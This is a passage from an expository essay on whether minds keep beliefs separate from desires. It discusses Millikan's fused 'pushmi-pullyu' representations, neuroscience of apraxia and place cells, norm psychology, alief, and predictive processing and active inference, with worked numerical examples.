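Researchers have since divided the pathways more finely. *Organization of affordance processing in perception-action systems* describes a proposal with three streams, in which one controls the hand, another handles how tools work mechanically, and the third stores what they are for. *Object-directed action representations are componentially built in parietal cortex* fits the idea that some areas specialise in use. In brain scans, models based on the hand movements that objects require predicted activity in the supramarginal gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, but models based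 on how the objects look did not. Both kinds of model predicted activity in visual areas. Rounis and Humphreys criticise the original two-stream theory for not explaining how the streams combine to produce behaviour. Anatomists have found direct connections between the regions involved.

### Knowing what a thing is for and being able to use it

*Limb apraxia* is a difficulty with skilled, learned actions, such as using a toothbrush. Doctors have traditionally distinguished people who lose the idea of what to do with an object from people who still have the idea but perform the movement badly. Rounis and Humphreys describe several patients whose knowledge of objects did not match their ability to use them.

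Handling real objects improved the actions of one patient who had poor knowledge of what objects were, but it did not improve the patient's ability to identify them. The sight or feel of an object seems to have helped select the movement without help from that knowledge. When another patient, CD, saw an object, he could mime its use with his left hand but had trouble with his right. He could do it with his right hand if he heard the object's name. So he knew what the objects were for, and his right hand could perform the actions. Rounis and Humphreys suggest that seeing an object prompted several right-handed actions at once, making it hard for him to choose among them, whereas hearing its name prompted fewer.

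Other patients have trouble stopping an action that an object prompts. Researchers asked one woman with a degenerative brain disease to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on her left with its handle to the right, she tended to grab it with her right hand. She did this less when the cup was upside down, even though the handle was in the same position. Patients who only had to point at the cup did not make this error. In another experiment, patients who were asked to put the saucer on the cup put the cup on the saucer, though they could repeat the instruction correctly.

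These actions look a lot like the product of fused states that the rest of the mind normally restrains. The patients understood what they were supposed to do, but seeing the objects still triggered the usual action. People without brain damage show a slight form of this effect. In an experiment by Tucker and Ellis, participants pressed a button faster with the hand that was better placed to grasp an object's handle, even though their task was only to judge whether the object was upright.

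Apraxia is not good evidence that the brain keeps facts apart from goals. Brain damage can separate knowing what a toothbrush is from being able to brush with it, but wanting clean teeth is different from both, so this separation reveals little about goals. The two forms of apraxia also overlap, since few patients have one without some symptoms of the other.

### Maps and values that serve new goals

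The clearest cases of separation come from two other regions, the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex.

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from these cells while rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 small wells. One well, called "home", reliably supplied food, and the researchers chose a different home well each day. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its location to the home well. The rat could start from almost anywhere, so it can't have stored a ready-made response for every trip. The same place cells served as a map to a new goal each day.

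The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, seems to hold values that are not tied to particular movements. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was equally willing to take one drop of the first juice or three drops of the second, the two offers were worth the same to that monkey. Many cells tracked value measured this way, regardless of which side of the screen the offer was on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it. Platt and Glimcher's parietal cells, by contrast, tracked the reward for a particular eye movement. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex also makes animals worse at adjusting their choices after outcome devaluation, as one would expect if it helps track what outcomes are currently worth.

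The frontal cortex can also hold plans separately from movement. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* models an experiment in which monkeys used a joystick to steer a cursor through a maze. Before the monkeys moved, different groups of cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex represented different steps of the route at the same time, such as right for the first step and left for the second. Activity in the primary motor cortex mostly reflected the monkeys' arm movements.

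Together, these regions come fairly close to a split design, with a map, a set of values and a plan that can all change separately. But the separation isn't complete, because place cells tend to cluster around spots where an animal has found rewards. What a rat wants therefore affects how detailed its map is in different places. A rat with a new goal can still use the map, though it may know the area around its old feeding places best.

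## Which sophisticated human thoughts describe and direct together?

A rat can use the same mental map to pursue a new goal, so humans aren't the only animals that can keep facts separate from goals. Millikan thinks that humans, like simpler animals, also have representations that describe and direct at once. She finds them in intentions, in people's grasp of social rules, in utterances such as "The meeting is adjourned" and perhaps in concepts such as rudeness.

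### Intentions

Many philosophers assume that a person can't sincerely intend to do something without believing she will do it. A woman who says she intends to catch the nine o'clock train, but doesn't expect to be on it, seems confused or insincere. Philosophers who recognise only beliefs and desires then have to ask whether "intending" to do something partly means believing one will do it. Millikan thinks the connection is instead biological, because the brain also uses the intention as its description of the future.

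In a well-known counterexample, Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but has no confidence that he is succeeding. This case would refute the claim that intending to do something means believing you will do it. It doesn't refute a biological connection between the two, because a mechanism can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. The example is still awkward for Millikan, because if the man keeps a spare sheet ready in case the tenth copy is too faint, he is planning around an estimate of what will happen that is separate from his intention.

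Millikan points out that intentions differ from the hen's food call. The call describes one thing (there is food here) and directs another (come and eat). The woman's intention describes and directs the same thing, her being on the nine o'clock train. The order of dependence is also reversed. Where the chick goes depends on where the food is, whereas the woman's picture of Friday morning depends on her goal and changes if she decides to take the ten o'clock train instead.

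These are probably not one kind of state. Both fit Millikan's definitions, but they go wrong in different ways. A chick can obey a false call or ignore a true one, whereas the woman's intention is false whenever it is unfulfilled. *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* (Danón, 2016) also distinguishes "pure" fused states, which trigger a response automatically, from more complex ones that allow a more flexible response. An intention that can wait until Friday is not pure. Evidence about chicks therefore gives little support to Millikan's view of intentions, which has to rest on her argument from economy.

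### "We don't eat peas with our fingers"

A parent who says this to a child seems to be reporting what people do, but the child has just shown that the report isn't quite true. Millikan thinks the sentence literally describes and prescribes at once, rather than describing and merely hinting at an order. It makes the child expect people to behave that way and makes her behave that way herself, which helps make the expectation true.

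She proposes that the thought behind the sentence also describes and directs at once. In unreflective moments, people grasp "what one does", or what a teacher or a guest does, as both a fact about the world and a rule they must follow. Her reason is that such thoughts could help people coordinate. Keeping to the right benefits each driver only if the others do the same, so each driver has to both expect it of others and do it. A single representation could produce both the expectation and the behaviour. A mechanism that spread useful rules this way would probably spread some useless ones too, which may be why people keep so many rules that coordinate nothing, like the one about peas.

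English has no special grammatical form for such thoughts, so speakers express them in ordinary statements. Millikan suggests this is why they are easy to overlook. An officer tells a soldier "You will report at six", and if all goes as it should, the soldier forms the intention without weighing up whether to go. Another example is a university catalogue's statement that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week, which tells professors what to do and students when to come. This example is weak because the students need only the description, and a sentence can inform one audience and direct another without producing a fused state in anyone.

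There is better evidence that norms can move people without any further reward. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) reviews findings that people tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and that players in anonymous, one-off games give away more money than they have to. We would expect this if grasping that something is what one does were enough to make a person do it, but also if people want to be fair and combine that desire with a belief about what fairness requires.

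Heyes also complains that researchers define norms as rules without explaining what a rule in the head is, if it isn't a sentence. A fused state is one possible answer. Three-year-olds who see a puppet do something differently from an adult protest with words like "No, it does not go like this!", which has the form of a description but is plainly meant to correct the puppet. However, Heyes argues that people handle norms partly through implicit processes that many species share and partly through explicit reasoning that children acquire from others. Millikan similarly allows that modern adults can separate a norm into what people do and what they should do. Psychologists can test how readily adults do this.

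### Do people separate "is" from "ought"?

Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as the food they ate and the music they listened to. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children from 4 to 13 tended to think it was bad for a Hibble to play with the toys that Glerks usually played with, though less so as they got older, and adults did not. Children were more tolerant when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals ("this one listens to this kind of music") instead of as members of a group.

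This fits the idea that children start with a single sense of how things are done and later learn to separate what people do from what they should do. But the children, who were neither Hibbles nor Glerks, were judging other people's behaviour, whereas Millikan's fused norms are supposed to direct a person's own.

A child could also get from "is" to "ought" by reasoning. Tworek and Cimpian suggest that people tend to explain regularities by the nature of the things involved. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, they think of the beauty of roses, and then easily conclude that giving roses is good. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this explanation. If it is right, the child infers a value from a plain description, so the description and the value are separate states. Heyes cites evidence that children can tell descriptive rules from prescriptive ones between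 the ages of three and five, about the age of the youngest children who disapproved of the odd Hibble. So the children probably had both ideas, and one influenced the other.

Adults do something similar when the behaviour is more realistic. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 people. In five of them, participants read about behaviours such as talking in a library or stealing a coworker's lunch. They rated from 0 to 100 how far others approved of each behaviour, how moral it was and how likely they were to do it themselves. They then read the same stories again, with the added information that either 20 or 80 percent of the people present were doing it, and gave new ratings. Learning that a behaviour was common raised all three ratings. Learning that it was uncommon lowered them, but by less. The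 size of the effect varied considerably from study to study.

This is weaker evidence for fused norms than it first appears, because one of the main questions was whether most people would approve of the behaviour, which is itself a question about how things are. If four out of five people in a library are talking, it is reasonable to conclude that talking there is acceptable to them. What participants personally considered moral is more relevant, and those answers moved less than their answers about what other people considered moral. Participants also changed their ratings less for harmful acts and personal preferences than for matters of fairness and convention. A person who hears that most of her colleagues steal lunches, and hardly changes her mind about stealing them, is treating what people do and what is right as separate questions.

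A newer study, *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* (Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results among 234 American children aged 6 to 9. On average, the children's views of what people should do depended on what was common, except in matters of personal preference. But when the researchers asked the same children before and after telling them what was common, the children did not consistently change their minds.

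### What counts as normal?

The word "normal" seems to combine what is common with what is good. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. Each person estimated either the average, the ideal or the normal amounts. Four of the results show the pattern and its limits.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
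| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. The average had more influence (a coefficient of 0.70) than the ideal (0.33). The doctor is one of the six exceptions. Three of the six were exceptions again when the researchers repeated the study with more people, so "normal" isn't simply a compromise between the average and the ideal.

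People also mix the average and the ideal when they judge which examples are typical. In a study of 542 people, participants considered a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories a more typical grandmother than one who bakes but sometimes gets grumpy, although they rated the grumpy one as closer to average. Across 48 descriptions of things from salads to hospitals, ratings of how average and how ideal an example was both helped to predict how typical people found it (0.52 for average and 0.39 for ideal).

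Bear and Knobe then tested whether people combine the two kinds of information when they learn about something new. They showed 302 people 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each. Each picture came with a grade from A to F for how well that stagnar worked, and the researchers chose the best length at random for each person. Some people then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, and others to make an average one. The normal stagnars people made reflected both the average length (0.23) and the ideal (0.32), though together these explained only 15 percent of the variation. The average stagnars reflected the average (0.50) but shifted slightly away from the ideal (−0.17).

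The people who made average stagnars had seen the same grades as everyone else, but their answers weren't drawn towards the ideal. This is a problem for any claim that the two kinds of information are fused. Bear and Knobe think that people store a single, undifferentiated sense of what is normal, partly because they use the idea so often and partly because they can learn it directly, for instance by hearing someone call a habit weird. But they accept that people might store the average and the ideal separately and combine them each time. Even if Bear and Knobe are right about storage, people can still access the average on its own. A sense of what is normal also doesn't direct anyone, because knowing that a long stagnar deserves an A is a judgment about its quality that someone with no interest in hunting could make.

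### Adjourning a meeting and calling someone rude

Suppose the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", but nobody listens and the members debate three more motions. We are inclined to say that they debated them after the meeting was adjourned, but also that the chair's words turned out not to be true. Millikan explains this by separating three things the sentence does. It reports a move in a procedure, much like a bid in a card game, and the report is true as soon as the right person says the words at the right time. It also leads people to expect the meeting to end, and this expectation is false. And it directs the members to end the meeting, which they don't do.

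Philosophers call such utterances *performatives*, because saying the words performs the act. They depend on the speaker's authority. A homeowner who puts up a sign reading "This road is legally closed" hasn't closed the road, so the sign is false.

Performatives are good examples of public signals that both describe and direct, but they are much weaker evidence about thoughts. When the chair declares a meeting closed, the secretary can write in the minutes that it ended at a quarter past four, and then stay to chat. She has used the description without following the direction, so the state that the declaration produces in her doesn't fuse the two.

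Millikan is more cautious about *thick concepts*, such as "rude" and "graceful", which seem to describe something and call for an attitude towards it. She proposes that "rude" describes behaviour as the kind that tends to offend people in the speaker's community, and that the word's function is to make the hearer take the same attitude. The word stays in use because hearers who saw the behaviour would usually agree. She claims only that these concepts are closely related to fused states, because having an attitude may not be the same as being directed to do something.

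An anthropologist can report that showing the soles of one's feet is rude in a certain country without being offended by it, which suggests that the description can be separated from the attitude. John McDowell argued in 1981 that separating them may be harder than this, because an outsider with no feel for the attitude couldn't predict which new cases insiders would apply the concept to. That is plausible for a concept as open-ended as rudeness, but his argument concerns how someone learns to apply the concept. Once a novelist has the feel for it, she can choose a rude remark for a character without feeling any offense herself.

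### Can a moral belief be a motive?

When someone judges that she ought to visit a sick friend, she seems both to state something that could be true or false and to have a motive to go. This puzzles philosophers who follow David Hume in thinking that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. In 1986 J. E. J. Altham gave the name *besire* to a single state that would be both a belief and a desire. If moral judgments are besires, someone who makes one needs no further desire in order to act.

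The usual objection is that the judgment can outlast the motive. A nurse who has always thought she should spend time with lonely patients, and has always done so, might become depressed. She might still think she should, and say so to a colleague, but feel no inclination to do it. Weakness of will raises a similar problem, since a person's motive to do what she thinks right can fade late in the evening while her opinion stays the same. Michael Smith, who tried to define the two directions of fit, used cases like these to argue that the judgment and the desire are distinct states.

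McDowell's work suggests the reply that the depressed nurse no longer sees her patients' loneliness quite as she used to. She would still describe it in the same words, but her appreciation of the situation has become clouded. That may be true of some people. However, unless something besides the missing motive shows that her view has changed, the reply just assumes that she couldn't see their loneliness as she used to without being moved to act.

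Another reply draws on Millikan's theory, in which a state can have a function that it fails to perform. The nurse's judgment might then still be directive, even though it fails to direct her. This would preserve the definition of a fused state but make it much less interesting. The nurse can still use her judgment to advise a colleague, to feel guilty or to decide that she needs treatment. A chick too ill to run to the hen, at least as Millikan describes chicks, can't use the information that there is food nearby for anything else. By the separability criterion, then, the nurse's judgment isn't fused, and it probably wasn't before she became ill either, since she could use it in the same ways then.

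### Fear on a glass floor

Visitors to the Skywalk, a glass-floored platform over the Grand Canyon, often say it is perfectly safe but step onto it hesitantly. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) attributes this hesitation to a state she calls *alief*. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a pattern of behaviour by association, and something in the person's surroundings or mind sets it off. On the Skywalk, these three parts would be the sight of the drop, fear and an urge to step back. Gendler holds that alief is more primitive than belief and activates behaviour directly, without a desire.

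This is very close to Millikan's account of fused states, and it improves on her human examples in one respect. The visitor wants to walk out and believes the floor will support her, so her ordinary belief and desire both favour walking on, yet something still holds her back. That something could well be a fused state by Millikan's definitions. A fear of drops presumably survived because it kept animals away from edges, which it could do only where there was an edge to fall from.

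But when two states are linked by association, one can usually occur without the other. A maintenance worker who crosses the glass every day may see the same drop and no longer feel afraid. Gendler's critics argue that different combinations of perception, imagination, emotion, and ordinary beliefs and desires can explain her cases without a new kind of state. Miyazono notes in *Aliefs and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Gendler regards alief as irreducible to these states.

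Albahari (2014) takes a middle position. She accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims. The Skywalk is a fairly good case of alief because the response is quick, involuntary and tied to one kind of sight. Someone who professes to oppose racism but treats people unfairly at work for years is a more doubtful case, because she may not believe everything she professes.

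### How much human planning is copied?

People might plan far less than they appear to. A student who applies to universities in her last year of school may do so because that is what people do at eighteen, or because it suits the sort of person she would like to be, rather than to work towards a career. The same might be true of most long-term planning. Very organised people, for example, may have picked up their routines for checking their own mistakes because they admired others who had them.

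One reason to take this seriously is that consequences often arrive too late for people to learn from them. If somebody orders a cake and it comes a week later, her pleasure in eating it is a poor guide to which of the week's actions led to it. Copying other people avoids this problem. Over many generations, people would tend to copy the routines of those who did well, so the surviving routines would look purposeful even if the people following them had never worked out why they succeed. This fits Millikan's view that copied behaviour can have functions of its own. It also gives her fused norms a much larger role, since "what one does" would guide whole careers as well as table manners.

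Some people expect training to turn an AI system's simple reflexes into a general ability to plan, and they take human development as a model. Human development supports that expectation less if human planning is mostly a collection of copied routines.

However, the evidence for this view comes largely from introspection, and the view seems too sweeping. A student who learns that her chosen course has closed can look for another route into the same career without having seen anyone else do so. People have also planned things nobody had done before, such as landing on the moon, though they relied on many inherited techniques. The rats that traced a path to a new feeding place each day show that some planning doesn't depend on culture at all. But they planned only across an arena, whereas the argument about copying concerns plans that take weeks or years.

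A copied routine doesn't have to be fused either. Someone who learns a soup recipe from her father may know what each step is for, and leave out the cream when a guest can't eat it. Someone else may follow the same recipe only as the way to make soup. Both copied the recipe, but only the first can use what she knows about cream for another purpose.

### Idle facts and distant wishes

Whatever the right account of norms and routines, people can know facts and have goals that aren't tied to any particular action. Someone may know for forty years that Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia and never act on it. She may also want it to rain tomorrow, which she can't bring about, or want a cure for her brother's illness with no idea where to look.

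Such states can go unused for a long time and then combine. Suppose a man has always wanted to find his birth mother but has no leads. He also knows, from a newspaper article he read out of boredom, that a certain hospital has kept all its old records. One day an aunt mentions that he was born there, and he writes to the hospital that evening. Until then, knowing about the records hadn't inclined him to write to anyone, and his wish to find his mother had nothing to do with hospitals.

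## Does predictive processing turn desires into beliefs?

The man who wrote to the hospital seems to have had two separate states, a wish to find his mother and a belief about old records. Some neuroscientists and philosophers would call both predictions. According to their view, *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts the signals arriving from the senses and works to reduce the errors. It can remove an error by changing the prediction, as when someone who expects yellow flowers in a vase sees red ones and soon expects red. It can also remove an error by changing the world. According to *active inference*, an extension of predictive processing that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, people act to make their predictions come true.

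A desire could then be just a prediction that the brain fulfils instead of revising. If so, one sort of state would both describe and direct throughout the mind, even in a search for a lost mother. That would make the case for fused states much stronger than any example about hens or table manners does.

### How can a prediction move an arm?

On the traditional picture, the brain chooses a movement and sends a command to the muscles. In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark explains how a prediction could cause the movement instead. When a woman reaches for a mug, her brain predicts the *proprioceptive* signals (those about where her limbs are and how hard her muscles are working) that she would receive if her hand were already there. Her hand is still by her side, so the actual signals don't match the prediction. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles that reduce the mismatch, until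 her hand reaches the mug.

This leaves no separate command for the brain to copy, so there is no efference copy. In Clark's account, the predicted feel of the movement both prepares the rest of the brain for what it will sense and produces the movement. He allows that one could equally well call these predictions "minimal motor commands", which specify a result and leave the details to the reflexes.

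Clark thinks perception and action still differ in their direction of fit, and he uses Anscombe's shopping list to explain how. In perception, the brain changes its prediction to fit the signals, and in action, the body changes the signals to fit the prediction. He thinks the brain performs the same kind of computation in both cases.

A simple sum shows what sort of state drives the movement. Let 0 be the position of the woman's hand at her side and 1 its position at the mug. Her senses indicate 0 and her brain predicts 1. The brain's estimate of where the hand is falls somewhere in between. It depends on the *precision* of each source, which is the weight the brain gives it:

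estimate = (precision of senses × sensed position + precision of prediction × predicted position) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose the prediction has a precision of 1. If the senses have a precision of 4, the estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.2. If they have a precision of only 0.25, the estimate is (0.25 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Either way, the reflexes move the hand to close the gap between its sensed position and the estimate. But the estimate shifts as the hand moves, so it stays ahead of the hand until the hand reaches the predicted position.

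| Actual position of the hand | Estimate when the senses have precision 4 | Estimate when the senses have precision 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state that drives the movement is therefore wrong about where the hand is for as long as the movement lasts. This makes it an odd kind of fused state, because the estimate moves the hand only while it is false, whereas a hen's food call can be true and still send the chicks running. When the hand is at 0 and the estimate is 0.8, the estimate matches neither where the hand is nor where the woman wants it.

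The estimate seems to be fused by the separability criterion, because a part of the brain that received only the figure 0.8 could not tell whether the hand was at 0 on its way to 1 or resting at 0.8. However, the calculation also contains the sensed and wanted positions as separate numbers, and the brain could change the wanted position from 1 to 0.5 without changing the sensed one. So whether this mind has beliefs apart from its desires depends on what else it can do with those two numbers.

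### A block on an imaginary spring

Engineers often split a controller into two parts, one that estimates what the machine is doing and one that uses the estimate to choose an action. According to the *separation principle* of control theory, they can design each part without considering the other and still get the best possible controller, but only under strict conditions. For example, the machine must respond linearly, the engineers must know how noisy its sensors are, and the estimator must have information about every force acting on the machine. Those forces include the controller's own pushes, so the estimator needs something like an efference copy.

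Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, compared a two-part controller of this kind with one based on active inference. Each had to bring a simulated one-kilogram block, which started at a random position and speed on a frictionless surface, to rest at a target. The two-part controller estimated the block's position and speed accurately and stopped it at the target in all five examples.

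The active inference controller had a false model of the block's surroundings, in which a spring pulled the block towards the target and a damper slowed it down. The controller predicted what it would sense if the spring and damper were real, and pushed the block to cancel the prediction errors. Its estimates of position and speed were very inaccurate, yet the block reached the target in all five examples.

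Baltieri and Buckley then added an outside force that neither controller's model included. The two-part controller let the block drift away from the target, and its estimates became inaccurate. The active inference controller held the block in place.

Much of the fused design's advantage comes from a technique called integral control. A controller that uses it keeps increasing its push for as long as an error lasts, much as someone might keep turning up the heating in a room that stays cold. Baltieri and Buckley show that their active inference controller is equivalent to a standard type of controller that includes this technique. The two-part controller they compared it with lacked integral control, but engineers can add it to a two-part design too. The simulation is good evidence that control doesn't require accurate perception, but much weaker evidence that a split design copes badly with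 surprises.

The block also illustrates what it would mean to fuse a goal with a world model. The controller's goal is the place where the imaginary spring would come to rest. An engineer could change the goal by moving that place, but this would also change the controller's predictions about the forces on the block. In a two-part controller, the engineer could change the target without changing the estimator.

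### What changes when the brain plans ahead?

The estimate that moves the woman's hand has to be false because it is about the present. An agent with a plan can represent its present situation accurately while aiming at a different one, because the plan is about the future. In newer versions of active inference, the agent uses this by predicting what each possible action would lead to and comparing the results, rather than only cancelling present errors.

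It does this by calculating the *expected free energy* of each action, for which Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, give this formula, here without its time labels:

*G*(*u*) = *D*[*Q*(*o* | *u*) ‖ *P*(*o* | *c*)] − *E*[ln *Q*(*o* | *s*, *u*)]

In the formula, *u* is an action, *o* is what the agent observes next, *s* is the state of the world that produces the observation, and *c* stands for the agent's preferences. *Q*(*o* | *u*) is how likely the agent thinks each observation is if it takes the action. *P*(*o* | *c*) is how strongly the agent prefers each observation, expressed as a probability. *D* measures how much the expected observations differ from the preferred ones, and Friston and colleagues call this part the *risk*. The rest of the formula, including its minus sign, is the *ambiguity*, which is how unsure the agent would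 be of its next observation even if it knew the state of the world. The agent favours actions with a low *G*.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, each leading to either a red room or a blue room. It has learned that the left door leads to a red room 90 percent of the time and the right door 20 percent of the time. It sees colours perfectly, so there is no ambiguity and *G* is just the risk. The table gives *G* for an agent that prefers red, with preferences of 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and for an agent with the opposite preferences.

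| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers red | 0 | 1.36 |
| Prefers blue | 1.76 | 0.04 |

If the agent chooses doors with probability proportional to e⁻ᴳ, as is usual, it takes the left door about 80 percent of the time when it prefers red and the right door about 85 percent of the time when its preferences are reversed. Its expectations about what is behind each door are the same in both cases.

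These preferences differ somewhat from ordinary desires. A door that always led to a red room would have a risk of 0.11, slightly worse than the left door's score, because the formula rewards an agent for matching its preferred proportions, as Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. Few people who prefer red rooms would want one room in ten to be blue. But the preferences are still separate from the agent's knowledge, as a split design requires.

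These models are usually set up with the same separation. One table of numbers, A, specifies what the agent will observe in each state, another, B, specifies how actions change the state, and a third, C, contains the preferences. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) likewise defines an agent with its preferences and its model of the environment as separate components.

In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum use a simple case to explain why this matters. An agent that prefers to see red explores its surroundings and finds only blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red, so they conclude that it has separate beliefs and desires. They call theories of this sort "preference" predictive processing. In the older "optimistic" kind, which includes the account of the moving hand, agents act because they predict good outcomes and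 refuse to revise those predictions.

Friston and colleagues similarly distinguish three types of behaviour. Reactive behaviour, such as that of a thermostat or a simple reflex, fulfils predicted sensations without anticipating the consequences. "Sentient" behaviour, in their technical sense, involves planning with expected free energy. Intentional behaviour, the most advanced type, adds a term for a goal that may be many steps away. The agent works backwards from this goal and avoids actions that would lead to a dead end. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might be capable of sentient behaviour and mammals of intentional behaviour. By this classification, the more sophisticated an agent's behaviour is, the more clearly the mathematics separates its goals from its predictions.

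### Why would anyone leave a dark room?

The dispute over desires has centred on a puzzle about motivation. If the brain works only to avoid prediction errors, a person should shut herself in a dark, quiet room, where she could predict everything she senses. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues that the available solutions either don't fit the evidence or would take too much computation.

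Defenders of the optimistic theory usually reply that people stubbornly predict good things for themselves, such as a full stomach. When a woman in a dark room gets hungry, this prediction becomes false, and she can make it true again only by leaving to find food. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark defends the idea that desires are webs of predictions, writing that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". The precision of a prediction determines how strongly it moves someone to act.

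Klein later raised a further objection, which Junker and colleagues explain with an example. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to survive long periods of thirst. Otherwise, after a day without water, her brain might learn to expect that she stays thirsty. But she should stop acting on it as soon as she hears that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need others for seawater, a stranger's glass, the hours before an operation, and so on. The list would soon become unmanageable, which was also Ginsberg's objection to universal plans. With separate beliefs and desires, she could stop wanting tap water and leave her other beliefs as they were.

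Clark could reply that a more general prediction, such as "I stay healthy", might outweigh the one about drinking. The woman would then need no list of exceptions, because she could work out that contaminated water would make her ill. This seems the best reply available, but Clark would concede a lot by making it, because the general prediction would then play the role of a desire in practical inference. It would stay fixed while she learned new facts about water, and she would combine it with those facts to decide what to do.

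Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object to predictive processing's account of movement. They argue that a single state can't represent both that a person's hand is by her side and that she wants it on a mug. On this account, her brain has to give high precision to the prediction that her hand is on the mug in order to move it there, which means giving the senses less weight. The brain would therefore have to suspend its perception of the hand until the movement was over. But people can monitor their movements while making them, and they correct a reach if something unexpectedly disturbs it.

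The corrections are weaker evidence than they seem, because Baltieri and Buckley's controller also corrected for an unexpected force even though its estimates were wrong. A small error in the estimate can even produce a stronger push than a large one, since their equations multiply the error by the precision of the senses. With the woman's hand at position 0, senses with precision 4 give an error of 0.2 and a push of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, while senses with precision 0.25 give an error of 0.8 and a push of only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the senses had a precision of 99, the estimate would be off by only 0.01 and the push would be 0.99.

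Accurate senses cause a different problem. If the brain can revise the wanted position, the same weighted error that pushes the hand towards the mug also pushes the wanted position back towards the hand. Trusting the senses more makes both effects stronger, and the woman might stop predicting that her hand will be at the mug. The brain can protect the prediction by discounting the senses. It could also leave the wanted position unchanged wherever the hand is, but it would then be treating that position differently from an ordinary belief. So the main problem for the optimistic theory is that the brain has to keep a goal despite evidence that should change a belief, rather than that people perceive their hands too well.

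Yon and colleagues also discuss addiction, in which people can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Different mechanisms seem to underlie the expectation and the compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can likewise feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are good reasons to think that a belief about an action's results can be separate from whatever drives the action, but they don't show that an ordinary desire drives it. A craving that starts at the sight of a syringe could be a fused state, like the fear of a visitor on a glass floor who believes the floor is safe.

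Junker and colleagues raise another, less persuasive problem. A donkey stands exactly between two equally attractive bales of hay. If its choice depends only on which prediction is more precise, and both are equally precise, nothing seems to break the tie. The obvious answer is that random noise in the brain would soon favour one bale. Junker and colleagues reply that the donkey would then no longer face two equal options. But the noise might affect only which way the donkey starts to walk, while it still wants both bales equally. A theory with separate desires also needs some way to break ties.

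### One currency, one kind of state, or one job?

People who say that desires are really predictions could mean that the same mathematics can express beliefs and desires, that the brain uses the same kind of neural state for both, or that the two work the same way. The mathematical claim is correct, and the claim about neural states is still open. The evidence counts against the third claim, except perhaps in the control of movement.

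#### A shared mathematical currency

Preferences are easy to express as probabilities. Suppose an agent gives red a value of 2.2 and blue a value of 0. Raising the number e to these powers gives about 9 and 1, and dividing each result by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1. These are the preferences of the agent that favoured the left door. The conversion works for any set of values, so we can't learn from it how a particular mind stores its goals. An agent that records both its beliefs and its preferences as probabilities still needs to keep them separate.

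In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) built a simulated agent that kept its beliefs and goals separate but used the same free energy formula for both. The agent lived on a ring of 16 cells. Its sensor registered only whether the concentration of a chemical was high or low, and its motor moved it to the next cell 75 percent of the time and otherwise left it in place. The agent used the formula with its beliefs to work out where it was, and with its goals, represented as a target distribution, to choose its next move.

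The agent could not find its target just by responding to the sensor, because another cell had the same concentration. It succeeded by keeping track of its position. McGregor and colleagues note that the usual form of active inference in neuroscience doesn't separate the agent's beliefs from its target, but that doing so adds little computation, because the same formula works for both. So even if the brain uses a single formula, that is no obvious reason for its beliefs and goals to merge. Friston has acknowledged that there is "no free lunch" in replacing goals with predictions, since the problem is just as hard to compute in either form.

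The mathematics is also less unified than it appears. Gottwald and Braun found that active inference models use more than one method to combine what the agent expects with what it wants, and that no basic principle determines which method is right. In the most common version, perception and action in effect minimise two different quantities, which is a choice by the designers rather than a consequence of the theory.

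Some of Friston's supporters make a more sweeping argument. According to the *free energy principle*, anything that keeps itself in existence, whether a bacterium, a birch tree or a person, behaves as if it were minimising free energy. Some theorists conclude that goals and desires do not really exist. Junker and colleagues point out that such a description doesn't have to specify how the thing works. A person could behave as if she were minimising free energy because she has separate beliefs and desires that keep her alive. Klein accepts that the principle might avoid the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true.

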